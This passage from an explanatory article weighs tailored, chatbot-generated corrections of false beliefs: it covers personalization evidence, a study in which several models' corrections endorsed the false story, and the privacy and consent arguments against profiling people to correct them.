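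Neither result shows how much personalization contributed. Measuring that would require giving some believers the same facts in a fixed order, regardless of the reasons they gave for their beliefs. The conversations also require people to take part, and Noels and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of getting voters to talk to a chatbot currently limits its reach. People trying to correct false beliefs therefore have the same difficulty reaching an audience as propagandists do.

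### Corrections that support the false claim

Anyone who generates tailored corrections in bulk should check what the corrections claim. In Macko's multilingual study, texts meant to oppose a false story agreed with it about as often as they disagreed. The models whose texts tended to agree included Gemma 3, Qwen3 and the newest Llama model tested. Removing refusals and garbled texts didn't change the pattern.

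Macko suspects that the failures came from the prompts, which described the stories in a way that favoured the false version. If so, a better prompt might prevent most of them. But a charity could easily make the same mistake by pasting a rumour into its request, and staff who don't read the language of the answer could send out a well-tailored falsehood without noticing. The library could catch such errors by comparing the hours in every version with the timetable before posting any of them.

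### Whether to profile people in order to correct them

The case for profiling starts from the fact that adapting a message to its audience is ordinary good practice. Doctors explain the same diagnosis differently to a child and to a colleague, and nobody calls that manipulation. If propagandists tailor their messages and fact-checkers refuse to, some readers may find only the false version relevant to them. Carrella and colleagues note that, in surveys, people accept personalised content more readily than the data collection behind it.

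That last finding counts against profiling too, because it suggests that people enjoy the service without agreeing to what it requires. A system that tailors corrections to people's politics or ethnicity has to store or guess those traits, and someone else could later use the records to mislead them. Corrections based on wrong guesses suit people worse than generic ones, and even correct guesses can lead to stereotypes. Private corrections are also hard to scrutinise. If a health service told each group something different about a vaccine, even with good intentions, outsiders couldn't easily check that every version was accurate.

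On the present evidence, the case against basing corrections on people's profiles is stronger. None of these experiments shows that such a correction improves someone's accuracy more than a good generic one. Responding to what people have said looks more promising and needs no hidden file on them. Consent would remove part of the objection, for instance if readers could choose a shorter or simpler explanation. In the town's forum, the library can reply publicly to the person who found it dark in February, so everyone else can read the reply and check it against the hours on the door.
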